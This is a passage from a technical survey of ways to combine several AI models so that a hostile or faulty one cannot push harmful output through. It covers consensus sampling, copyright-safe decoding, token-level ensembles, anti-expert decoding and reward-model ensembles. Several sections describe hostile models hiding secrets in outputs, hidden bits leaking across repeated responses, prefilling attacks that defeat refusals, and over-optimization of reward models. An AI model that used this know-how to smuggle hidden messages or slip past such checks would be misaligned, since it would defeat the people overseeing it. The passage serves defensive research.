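The chosen group leaves out only s − 1 of the k models, so for any output, the s models with the lowest probabilities include at least one member of the group. The highest of those s probabilities is therefore at least as large as the lowest probability within the group. The mean of the s probabilities, L(y), is at least 1/s of the highest, and summing over all outputs gives Z ≥ O / s.

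In the example above, the honest models' overlap is 0.9, so the bound on abstention for one attempt is 1 − 0.45, which matches the 55% in the table. If their overlap were 0.2, each attempt could fail 90% of the time. The program might then need 22 attempts to bring abstention below 10%, and its risk could be about 9 times the average of the safest two models. With an overlap of 0.001, it might need about 4,600 attempts, and its risk could be 1,800 times that average. Low overlap therefore means either frequent abstentions or a weak guarantee.

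### A test with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output, such as a vulnerability planted in a long program or a secret hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal such an output, because the hostile model gives it a much higher probability than the honest ones do.

They tested this on 30 short image prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", using the open image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every image. The results for s = 2 are below, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

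| Method | Abstained | Released a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The paper calls this a sanity check that the mechanism behaves as predicted on a real image model. The hostile source was easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero. A skilled attacker would try to stay close to the ordinary model, which this check doesn't test. The 33% for averaging follows from having one hostile source out of three.

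The two honest sources were also the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. In theory, each attempt then fails half the time, so the abstention rates should be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% for R = 1 to 4. The observed rates are consistent with these, but the zero at R = 4 was partly luck, because a true rate of 6.25% would produce no abstentions in 30 prompts only about one time in seven.

A second experiment used 64-bit strings and a less obvious hostile source. One honest source chose each bit by flipping a fair coin, and the other made each bit a one 52% of the time. The hostile source also flipped a fair coin for each bit, except at a few positions where its bits encoded a secret. The fair coin would match a one-bit secret half the time, so consensus sampling had little basis for rejecting the hostile source's strings. The method suppressed 16-bit secrets much more strongly, because the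 fair coin would match one only once in 65,536 draws.

### The origin in copyright protection

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for stopping models from copying their training data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. A model is near access-free if, for every such work, it is at most 2^b times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output, where b is a budget in bits. If the safe model would almost never reproduce the work by accident, a model with a small budget will almost never reproduce it either.

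To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. For every work, the model that was not trained on it is safe. They combine the models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output and dividing by the sum of these lower probabilities, Z, which measures the models' overlap. The result gives no output more than 1/Z times the probability that either model gives it, so the budget is log₂(1/Z) bits. A second version uses the rescaled geometric mean of the two probabilities and limits the KL divergence instead.

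In one example, two models have each memorized a different work. Each model returns its memorized work half the time and otherwise returns outputs that both models share. Each work has zero probability under the other model, so the lower of its two probabilities is zero, and the combined model returns only the shared outputs. The overlap is 0.5 and the budget is one bit.

Another version starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws an output and accepts it only if the full model's probability is at most a set multiple of each half-data model's probability, and otherwise draws again. Vyas and colleagues tried this on a small image model whose training data included many copies of two pictures. The method rejected 3.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 released images copied either picture. The budget was 501 bits, which is small relative to their estimate that a model without access to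 a given picture would produce it with a probability of around 2^−7,680.

The first version has no abstention step, so it can output a copied work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves this with a contrived training method whose models return a work in full when a prompt describes its ideas. The model trained on the work always returns it, and the other almost never does. The work is then the only output they share, so rescaling raises its probability to one. The budget for that prompt is huge, so the theorem still holds but guarantees almost nothing. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and a small R would almost always abstain here.

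### Long texts have little overlap

Vyas and colleagues also trained pairs of language models on separate halves of a large collection of web text. The budget averaged 0.508 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals.

At 0.228 bits per token, a text of 100 tokens uses about 23 bits, or an overlap of roughly one in 7 million. With so little overlap, a consensus sampler that had to match whole texts would almost always abstain. For copyright, 23 bits may be acceptable, because the models' own uncertainty was about 3.2 bits per token, or more than 300 bits for a passage of that length. There is no such margin for a harmful output that an honest model produces once in a million times, because that probability corresponds to only about 20 bits.

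Models' overlap on whole texts can be larger than this estimate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two models with different punctuation habits. A good model continues whatever convention the text already uses, so the two models may disagree strongly only the first time the convention appears. But Kalai and colleagues accept that independently trained models may overlap very little on long texts, and they call this a crucial limitation.

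Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce abstention but tested none of them. Short, constrained answers help most. Two models that say "yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have an overlap of 0.9, and answers such as chemical formulas may also overlap well. For longer answers, a small trusted model could write while several large models supply short hints or check the result. Developers could also train models to stay close to the small one, or multiply the acceptance probability by 2^B, capped at one, which reduces abstention but makes the bound on risk 2^B times weaker.

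Later copyright methods moved away from strict agreement between whole texts. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) reports that its method reproduced substantially less memorized text than Vyas and colleagues' method. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), He, Hayase and colleagues keep a stronger model within a set KL divergence of one safe model.

A budget that grows with every token may guarantee nothing. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compared budgets, measured in nats, with the surprisal of protected passages, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the safe model gives them. Once the budget reaches a passage's surprisal, the system could reproduce that passage every time without exceeding the budget. At the 3 nats per token used for Anchored Decoding, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, but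 the median surprisal of a 50-token passage was only about 160 nats. Even a total budget of 100 nats would allow such a passage up to 63% of the time, because a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average.

Vijayavallabh's alternative is to draw n complete answers from the safe model and release one of them, chosen by any rule. No output is then more than n times as likely as under the safe model, however long it is. The proof is the same as for the R attempts in consensus sampling. But this method needs one model that the developer already trusts as safe, and it can't produce an answer that this model never would. It also gave worse answers than Anchored Decoding when both were allowed the same amount of computation.

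### Repeated requests

Each of these guarantees covers a single response. If the safest s models have an average risk of one in a million on every request and R is 4, the chance of at least one unsafe output in 1,000 responses could reach 0.4%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that hostile models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information to one response. Consensus sampling gives the same results as a procedure that first draws R candidates from the safe models alone, then lets the hostile models influence only which candidate to release or whether to abstain. The hostile models can therefore influence a choice among only R + 1 outcomes, which carries at most about 2.3 bits when R is 4. Hidden messages can also accumulate across responses, so at that maximum rate the 67-bit card number in the image test could leak over 29 responses.

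Cohen proves that near access-freeness has the same problem. For any budget above zero, some model meets it on every prompt, relative to pure coin flips, yet lets a user recover the whole training set through enough requests. With a budget of 0.01 bits, for example, a model could return one bit correctly 50.35% of the time instead of 50%. A user who asked about 110,000 times and took the majority answer would be right about 99% of the time. A developer who relies on a limit per response therefore also needs a limit on the number of responses, or a separate check across them.

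### Replacing abstention with an answer

Frequent abstention makes a system less useful, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a way to eliminate it. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, makes the same R attempts but records the rejected candidates. If every attempt fails, it selects up to s candidates that came closest to acceptance. It scores each one by adding up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then releases the candidate with the highest score.

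This last step brings back a form of averaging, because strong support from a few models can now decide the result. In the example with one hostile model and s = 2, ordinary consensus sampling never releases the unsafe output and abstains 9% of the time after four attempts. Reliable Consensus Sampling always answers, but about 4.4% of its answers are unsafe. It gives an unsafe answer when at most one of the four rejected candidates is safe. The unsafe output then reaches the final comparison, where the hostile model's probability of 1 exceeds the 0.5 or 0.6 that a safe output can get.

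The paper's bound on risk has an extra term for this:

R · average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But if Z is small, R has to be very large before that happens, and a larger R also increases the first term. In the paper's own simulations, ordinary consensus sampling abstained about 72% of the time when unsafe models were a minority, so the new method would have had to fall back on rejected candidates about that often.

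The simulations used probabilities based on three Qwen models' outputs on harmful prompts, altered to represent the unsafe models. The table gives the percentage of requests with each result, averaged over different numbers of models and attempts.

| Unsafe models | Consensus: safe | Consensus: unsafe | Consensus: abstained | Reliable: safe | Reliable: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.39 | 7.82 | 71.79 | 82.88 | 17.12 |
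| Half | 15.83 | 11.65 | 72.52 | 81.49 | 18.51 |
| Colluding | 1.45 | 15.60 | 82.95 | 67.90 | 32.10 |

The paper reports a fivefold improvement in the "safe rate", which counts an abstention as a failure. But the share of requests that received an unsafe response also rose. It roughly doubled when unsafe models were a minority or colluded, and increased by more than half when they made up half the group. The new method does better among answered requests. With an unsafe minority, 83% of its answers were safe, compared with 72% for ordinary consensus sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, 68% were safe, compared with 9%.

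These percentages are hard to interpret as rates of harm, because the paper calls a response safe if a safe model generated it, whatever it contains. A hostile model can generate a harmless answer that the honest models also support, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such answers. The paper also describes a compromise in which the algorithm flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or choose a rejected candidate. That would halve the extra risk but bring back half of the abstentions.

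## Combining models while an output is being generated

Combining models one token at a time avoids the low overlap that makes consensus sampling abstain on long texts. A program collects each model's distribution over the next token, combines them, draws a token and repeats. It can nearly always continue, because it rescales the combined probabilities to sum to one at every step. But this repeated rescaling can raise the probability of an output to which one of the models assigned almost none.

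### Tokens against whole outputs

Let h be the text so far and t a possible next token. The two basic rules are

Average: p(t | h) = w₁·p₁(t | h) + … + wₙ·pₙ(t | h)

Product: p(t | h) = p₁(t | h) · … · pₙ(t | h) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the sum of the products over all tokens. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes averaging as the conventional method. *When to Ensemble* (2025) tries the geometric mean instead when the average spreads its probability too thinly over many tokens.

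Suppose two models can return only three outputs, Ax, Ay and Bz. Each starts with A or B with equal probability, and z always follows B. After A, model 1 gives x a probability of 0.999 and y 0.001, while model 2 does the reverse.

| | Ax | Ay | Bz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| Product of whole outputs | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Product token by token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
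| Average, either way | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the probabilities of whole outputs gives Bz almost every time, since it is the only output that is likely under both models. If the program multiplies token by token instead, it draws A half the time, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token. It then chooses between x and y, which both have a product of about 0.001. Rescaling raises each to 0.5, so Ax ends up 500 times as likely as under model 2. The product now gives the same result as the average, and neither model's soft veto has any effect.

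The rescaling discards Z(h), which measures how badly the models disagree after A, where it is about 0.002, compared with 1 after B. A program could keep the veto by abstaining instead of rescaling, but with a 5% chance of abstaining at each token, it would finish only 0.6% of 100-token texts.

Averaging token by token can also give different results from averaging whole outputs. Suppose model 1 starts with A 99% of the time and always continues safely. Model 2 starts with A only 1% of the time, but its next token after A is unsafe half the time. Everything that starts with B is safe. Averaging whole outputs gives an unsafe result 0.25% of the time. Averaging token by token gives A a probability of 50% and an unsafe token after A a probability of 25%. The combined output is then unsafe 12.5% of the time, although neither model alone produces an unsafe output more than 0.5% of the time.

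By Bayes' theorem, the whole-output average would shift weight to model 1 as soon as A appeared, because model 1 is far more likely to start that way. The token-level average keeps its weights fixed, so model 2 counts equally in continuing a text it would almost never have started. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of mismatch as a reason to prefer products.

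### Keeping several drafts

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the difference between the token-level and whole-output products on real text. They gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. The token-level product gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy", because each next word is plausible under both prompts. The whole-output product favored names such as Carl Sagan.

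As a check, they scored 200 completions under a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-output product's scores, but only 0.090 with the token-level product's scores.

Nobody can multiply the probabilities of every possible text, so Chan and colleagues approximate the result by keeping several drafts at once:

1. Extend each draft by one token from the combined distribution.
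2. Multiply the draft's weight by the Z(h) that ordinary decoding discards.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of drafts in proportion to their weights.

With ten drafts in the Ax, Ay, Bz example, about five start with A. Their weights then fall 500-fold, and copies of the drafts that start with B replace nearly all of them. The method is the same as ordinary token-level combination when there is only one draft, and it approaches the whole-output result as the number of drafts grows.

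The extra drafts take time. On one task, Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 seconds per answer alone, 1.93 seconds with two prompts combined token by token, and 4.62 seconds with ten drafts. Models with different vocabularies have to work byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

### Which rule gives better answers?

Chan and colleagues then compared four rules on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model with two prompts and combined the two resulting distributions using ten drafts. They used the geometric mean as the product. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

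| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Structured documents | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The minimum scored higher than the average in all 15 comparisons across the three models, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. It beat the better of the two prompts in nine comparisons, none of them on multiple-choice questions. The gains came mainly from questions where both prompts sometimes led to correct answers.

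Chan and colleagues point out that an exact average of whole outputs can't be more accurate than its best member. Sampling from it amounts to picking a member at random, so its accuracy is the mean of theirs. (With only ten drafts, the measured average sometimes came out higher.) For the same reason, a whole-output average is never safer than its safest member or more harmful than its most harmful one, but a rescaled product can be either.

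Chijiwa and colleagues found almost no difference between the product and the average when they combined Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B token by token. On school mathematics, the product scored 81.12% and the average 81.88%, compared with 76.65% for the better model alone. The average also scored 0.6 to 2 percentage points higher than the product on three other tests. With a smaller pair of models, each rule scored higher on two of the four tests.

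Averaging could do better than either model alone here because the program always chose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Each step then works somewhat like a vote, and a token with fairly high probability under both models can be chosen over one model's mistaken first choice.

The product did much worse than the average when the program handled the models' vocabularies badly. Qwen2.5-3B has 151,665 tokens and Falcon3-7B has 131,072, but they share only 63,552. A simple workaround gives a token zero probability under any model that lacks it. Under the product, each zero became a hard veto based on how a model divides up words, regardless of what the text meant. The product's score on school mathematics fell to 27.60%, while the average still scored 80.74%. On a set of harder questions from many subjects, the product scored 1.93% and the average 42.71%.

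These tests measured only whether answers were correct. They suggest that a veto rule doesn't have to make answers worse, but they don't show how well it blocks harmful ones.

### Dividing by an anti-expert

An early method for reducing toxic text multiplies by one model and divides by another. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine a base model P with an "expert" P⁺, trained on acceptable text, and an "anti-expert" P⁻, trained on toxic text:

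p(t | h) ∝ P(t | h) · ( P⁺(t | h) / P⁻(t | h) )^α

A token's score falls as the anti-expert assigns it more probability. If the expert assigns a token a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert assigns it 0.10, the ratio is 0.1. With α at 2, the value Liu and colleagues used to reduce toxicity, the token's score falls 100-fold before rescaling.

The division can also raise a token's weight when the anti-expert gives it a very low probability. If the anti-expert gives a token 0.001 and the expert gives it 0.01, its weight rises 100-fold. To keep this from promoting nonsense, the program first removes every token outside the base model's most probable ones. This gives the base model a veto that the other two models can't override.

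Liu and colleagues trained both helper models on public comments that people had labeled for toxicity. They then generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a lower value usually means more fluent text.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | Perplexity |
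|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| GPT-2 with both | 12.8% | 32.41 |

The anti-expert accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity, and adding the expert restored much of the lost fluency. Human raters found the full method's text as fluent as GPT-2's, and they judged it less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. Training on only about 650 toxic comments was enough for a large reduction. But the prompts were harmless, so the test doesn't show how the method handles users who deliberately seek toxic text.

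### When the veto falls on a refusal

A veto can also suppress the tokens of a refusal. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the first word of a refusal 0.001, while a small safety-trained model gives them 0.01 and 0.98. Multiplying the probabilities makes "Sure" almost ten times as likely as the refusal, because the large model's 0.001 for the refusal is a stronger veto than the small model's 0.01 for "Sure". Averaging them makes the two about equally likely.

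Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, point out that an earlier method considers only tokens near the top of both models' lists, so it discards a refusal's tokens if the large model ranks them too low. They also found that no fixed setting for the small model's influence worked well when a model with 1.1 billion parameters steered one with 13 billion. More influence made the large model much worse at mathematics, while less influence left the system open to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer.

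Their solution switches between two rules while generating the answer. The program regularly measures how often the combined system accepts the small model's proposed tokens. If the two models mostly agree, it draws from the tokens that both rank highly. If they don't, it draws from the top tokens of either model, which lets the small model introduce a refusal that the large model would have blocked. Wang and colleagues report that the method gave the large model the intended resistance to such attacks while keeping it helpful on ordinary requests.

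When agreement is high, the program also uses the large model alone if none of that model's top few tokens are on the shared list. This preserves the large model's abilities but removes the small model's veto at those steps.

### Keeping a record of earlier objections

A token-level product can also reproduce a text that only one model has memorized. Suppose model 1 has memorized a 50-word passage and gives each next word a probability of 0.999, while model 2 gives it 0.2. Model 2 alone would write the whole passage with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁵. But the geometric mean is rescaled at each step, which keeps model 2's low probabilities from accumulating over the passage. Each memorized word gets at least 94%, so a program that always picks the most probable word copies the entire passage.

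CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) describe in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, keeps track of them. It combines two models trained on separate sets of copyrighted works. At each step, it chooses the next-token distribution p that minimizes the larger of two quantities, one for each model i:

KL( p ‖ pᵢ(· | h) ) + ln( p(h) / pᵢ(h) )

The second term grows as model i gives the text so far a lower probability. The solution is a product of powers of the two distributions, with exponents that change as the text grows:

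ln p(t | h) = a · ln p₁(t | h) + b · ln p₂(t | h) + c

Here a and b are at least zero, and c makes the probabilities sum to one. If model 1 has assigned the text so far a higher probability than model 2 has, CP-Fuse either chooses weights expected to even out the two models' totals or draws the next token from model 2 alone. In the 50-word example, model 2 would soon determine the next tokens.

Abad and colleagues tested this on deliberately overtrained models. They split each data set into two halves of 3,000 texts, trained a model on each half for 50 rounds, and prompted the system with the beginnings of the training texts. The table gives the average length of exact copying, in characters, among the worst 5% of outputs for the first half. Another language model rated the fluency of new stories from 1 to 5.

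| System | Code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories | Story fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on these texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 | 2.17 |
| Model trained on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 | 2.16 |
| Product with fixed equal weights | 273 | 342 | 37 | 2.15 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 | 2.17 |

CP-Fuse copied little more than a model that had not been trained on the texts, with no measurable loss of fluency. It also solved 47% of problems in one programming test, compared with 43% and 42% for the original models. A filter that blocks exact copying of ten-token sequences did worse, with a fluency of 1.70 and a programming score of 32%, partly because it introduced misspellings and broke code. CP-Fuse's protection depends on each protected work being in only one model's training data, because combining the models does not block a passage that both have memorized.

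CP-Fuse takes into account the tokens already generated but not those that could follow. In the Ax, Ay, Bz example, the models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so CP-Fuse still starts with A half the time. It then penalizes x and y equally and chooses between them at random, as the ordinary token-level product does.

Anchored Decoding, the copyright method of He and colleagues from the previous section, stays within its KL budget by taking a weighted geometric mean of the safe model and the riskier one. At each token, it gives the safe model just enough weight to meet that token's limit. Unlike token-level vetoes, these limits carry over to the whole text, because the text's KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

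The program saves unused budget for later tokens. It starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like memorized text, so the first tokens may come from the safe model alone. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping nearly all of the risky model's fluency and factual accuracy. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

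### Images and video

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, raise a similar problem. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the model computes a score, the direction in which the logarithm of the noisy image's probability rises fastest. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a program can try to sample from a product of models by adding their scores. Averaging the scores corresponds to taking a geometric mean of the models' probabilities, so it is a veto rule even though it is called averaging.

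Adding the models' scores at every step doesn't generally sample from the product of their distributions over finished images. Suppose two models each give a pixel's brightness a bell curve with a variance of 1. The product of the two curves has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 1.5. If the noise is added to each model's curve first, each has a variance of 2 and their product has a variance of 1. Adding the scores gives the score of this narrower curve, but sampling correctly requires the score of the one with a variance of 1.5.

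*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the two agree if, roughly, each model controls its own part of the image, independently of the rest, and all the models share a background distribution. The combination then multiplies the models' distributions and divides out the extra copies of the background, as the formula for pooling independent evidence divides out a shared prior. A safety model and an ordinary image model would rarely meet these conditions, because what makes an image harmful usually depends on the whole picture.

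A mixture avoids the problem, because adding noise to a mixture gives the same result as adding noise to each distribution and then mixing them. But a single model can then be enough to make an image acceptable, as with text.

Products can also reduce variety. Stapf, Acuaviva Huertos and colleagues (2026), in *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models*, combined diffusion models that predict video from different records of the past, such as recent frames and earlier views of the same place. A plain product put too much probability on whatever the models had in common. They therefore raised each model's distribution to a power above one and divided out what it would predict without its record:

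pᵢ(x)^α · bᵢ(x)^(1−α), with α greater than 1

This has the same form as DExperts, except that it has no separate expert and uses the uninformed prediction bᵢ as the anti-expert. It suppresses false predictions and narrows the correct ones less than a higher power alone would, but it can also make genuine, less common outcomes rarer. Stapf and colleagues report better consistency with earlier frames and better navigation. They did not test whether the method makes harmful images or video less likely.

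## Combining several reward models

A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and safe may train one reward model for each goal and add their scores. Another developer may train five reward models for the same goal, because any one of them will contain errors. These two cases need different rules, because a low score from one model usually indicates a real defect in the answer when the models cover different goals, but may just be a mistake when they all estimate the same goal.

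### Why adding rewards multiplies distributions

Adding scores looks like an averaging rule, but training turns the sum into a product. With a reference model q and a KL penalty of β, the best policy for the sum of two rewards is

p(y) = q(y) · exp( r₁(y) / β ) · exp( r₂(y) / β ) / Z

If p₁ and p₂ are the policies that the first and second rewards would produce alone, then p(y) is proportional to p₁(y) · p₂(y) / q(y). This is the formula for pooling independent evidence when the models share a prior.

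A product of probabilities can work as a veto because no probability exceeds one, which limits how far the other models can make up for a very small factor. Adding rewards multiplies factors of the form exp(r / β), which have no upper limit unless the reward r has one. Whether a sum of rewards acts as a veto therefore depends on the range of the rewards. If rewards have no maximum, a high enough reward from one model outweighs any finite low reward from another and makes the output acceptable. If rewards have a maximum but no minimum, a low enough reward from one model makes an output arbitrarily unlikely, whatever the other models return.

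Suppose two answers have scores for helpfulness and safety of (10, −3) and (2, 2), and the reference model gives them equal probability. With β = 1, the rules give:

| Rule | (10, −3) | (2, 2) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 4 | First answer 20 times as likely |
| Minimum | −3 | 2 | Second answer 148 times as likely |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −3.05 | −0.25 | Second answer 16 times as likely |

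The unsafe answer has the higher sum because its helpfulness score more than makes up for its safety score. The log-sigmoid rule also adds two numbers, but first transforms each score so that it can't rise above zero.

### Turning a sum into a logical "and"

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid rule by asking what the trained model should do. They want it to sample from the reference model's outputs on the condition that the output is good. By Bayes' theorem, that distribution is

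p(y) = q(y) · P(good | y) / Z

Training on a reward u with β = 1 gives the distribution q(y) · exp(u(y)) / Z, which equals q(y | good) if u(y) = ln P(good | y).

The next step is to get this probability from a reward model. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score r₀. The reward then becomes

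u(y) = ln σ( r(y) − r₀ )

When a model has several goals, it should sample outputs that are good on all of them. If the judgments on different goals are independent for a given output, the probability that all are favorable is the product of the probabilities for each goal. When each of these is the sigmoid of a reward model's score, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the log-sigmoids of the scores.

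With both reference scores at zero, the answer with scores (10, −3) has a 0.99995 probability of being good on helpfulness and 0.047 on safety, for a product of 0.047. The answer with scores (2, 2) has a probability of 0.88 on each, for a product of 0.78. Raising the first answer's helpfulness score from 10 to 1,000 would barely change its product, since the probability can rise only from 0.99995 to 1. Lowering its safety score to −20 would cut the product to about two in a billion.

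Wang and colleagues give an example in which two answers get the same plain sum. One has a 90% chance of being good on each of two goals, and the other has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores are log odds, so adding them multiplies the odds, and 9 × 9 and (45/55) × 99 both equal 81. The chances of being good on both goals are 81% and about 45%, so the log-sigmoid rule makes the balanced answer about 1.8 times as likely.

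The independence assumption matters because separate reward models don't show how their judgments are related. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each of two goals, the rule always uses 25% as its chance of being good on both, though the actual chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

The choice of reference answer sets the score, r₀, around which the reward levels off. Well below r₀, each extra point of score adds nearly a full point of reward, while well above it an extra point adds almost nothing. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they set the reference for each prompt at the estimated score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. Lowering the reference for one goal makes its reward level off at a lower score, so training concentrates on the other goal.

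Experiments with the sum of log-sigmoids used public preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a small reward model for each. The two settings were best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191, and RLHF with different KL penalties. In best-of-k sampling, a program draws k answers and releases the one with the highest combined reward. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. The sum of log-sigmoids won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores in both settings. It also produced more answers with similar scores on the two goals, whereas the raw sum often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other.

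The advantage appeared even in best-of-k sampling and under strong KL penalties, where a policy has little room to exploit reward errors. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage in these settings mainly to the logical "and". When the policy moved further from the starting model, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened. In tests on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. None of the tests measured how often the trained models gave seriously harmful answers.

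OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses another reward that requires success on two goals, safety and helpfulness. One model scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness on the same scale. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, and an unhelpful answer gets little even if it is safe. Offering a safe alternative when a full answer would break the rules counts as helpful, so it can get a higher reward than simply refusing.

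Under the standard training objective, a reward of zero is only a soft veto, which makes an answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, an answer with a reward of 0 is exp(−1/β) times as likely as one with a reward of 1. This ratio is about 1 in 22,000 when β is 0.1, but 37% when β is 1. Taking the minimum of several scores has the same weakness if the scores have a lower limit.

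### Several estimates of one goal

Reward models that estimate the same goal disagree because some of them are wrong. Relying on a single one risks over-optimization, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from a group (ensemble) of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

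*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from one cautious score:

r(y) = −β · ln( average of exp( −rᵢ(y) / β ) )

A soft minimum combines the models' scores by letting an adversary shift weight toward the lowest ones, subject to a KL penalty with coefficient β. When β is very large, the penalty prevents almost any shift, and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

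If every score is divided by β and then exponentiated, this cautious score becomes the harmonic mean of the separate scores. Rewards therefore follow the same order as the averages of probabilities described earlier. For the scores of 0 and 3 from the first section, with β = 1, the cautious score is 0.64, which lies between the minimum and the mean. The harmonic mean of n values is at most n times the lowest, so the cautious score exceeds the lowest score by at most β · ln n. With five models and β = 1, this limit is about 1.6 points.

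The table applies the rules to four answers that five models have scored, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Rule | All give 2.5 | One gives 10, four give 1 | One gives 10, four give 2.5 | All give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Cautious score | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.5 | −3.7 | −0.5 | 10 |

Suppose the second answer is bad and one faulty model gives it a 10. The mean ranks it above the first answer, which all five models rate at 2.5, while the other rules rank it lower. The variance penalty goes further than a veto because it can push the result below every individual score. It can also make a high score from one model lower an answer's result. Four models rate the third answer at 2.5. If the fifth did too, the result would be 2.5, but its score of 10 lowers the result to −0.5.

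The minimum also requires the models to use the same zero point. Training on preferences fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a model that adds 100 to every score fits the data equally well. This shift would not change how the mean ranks the answers, but that model's score would never be the lowest, so it could not veto any answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the scores for each pair of answers close to zero.

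### How well cautious ensembles work

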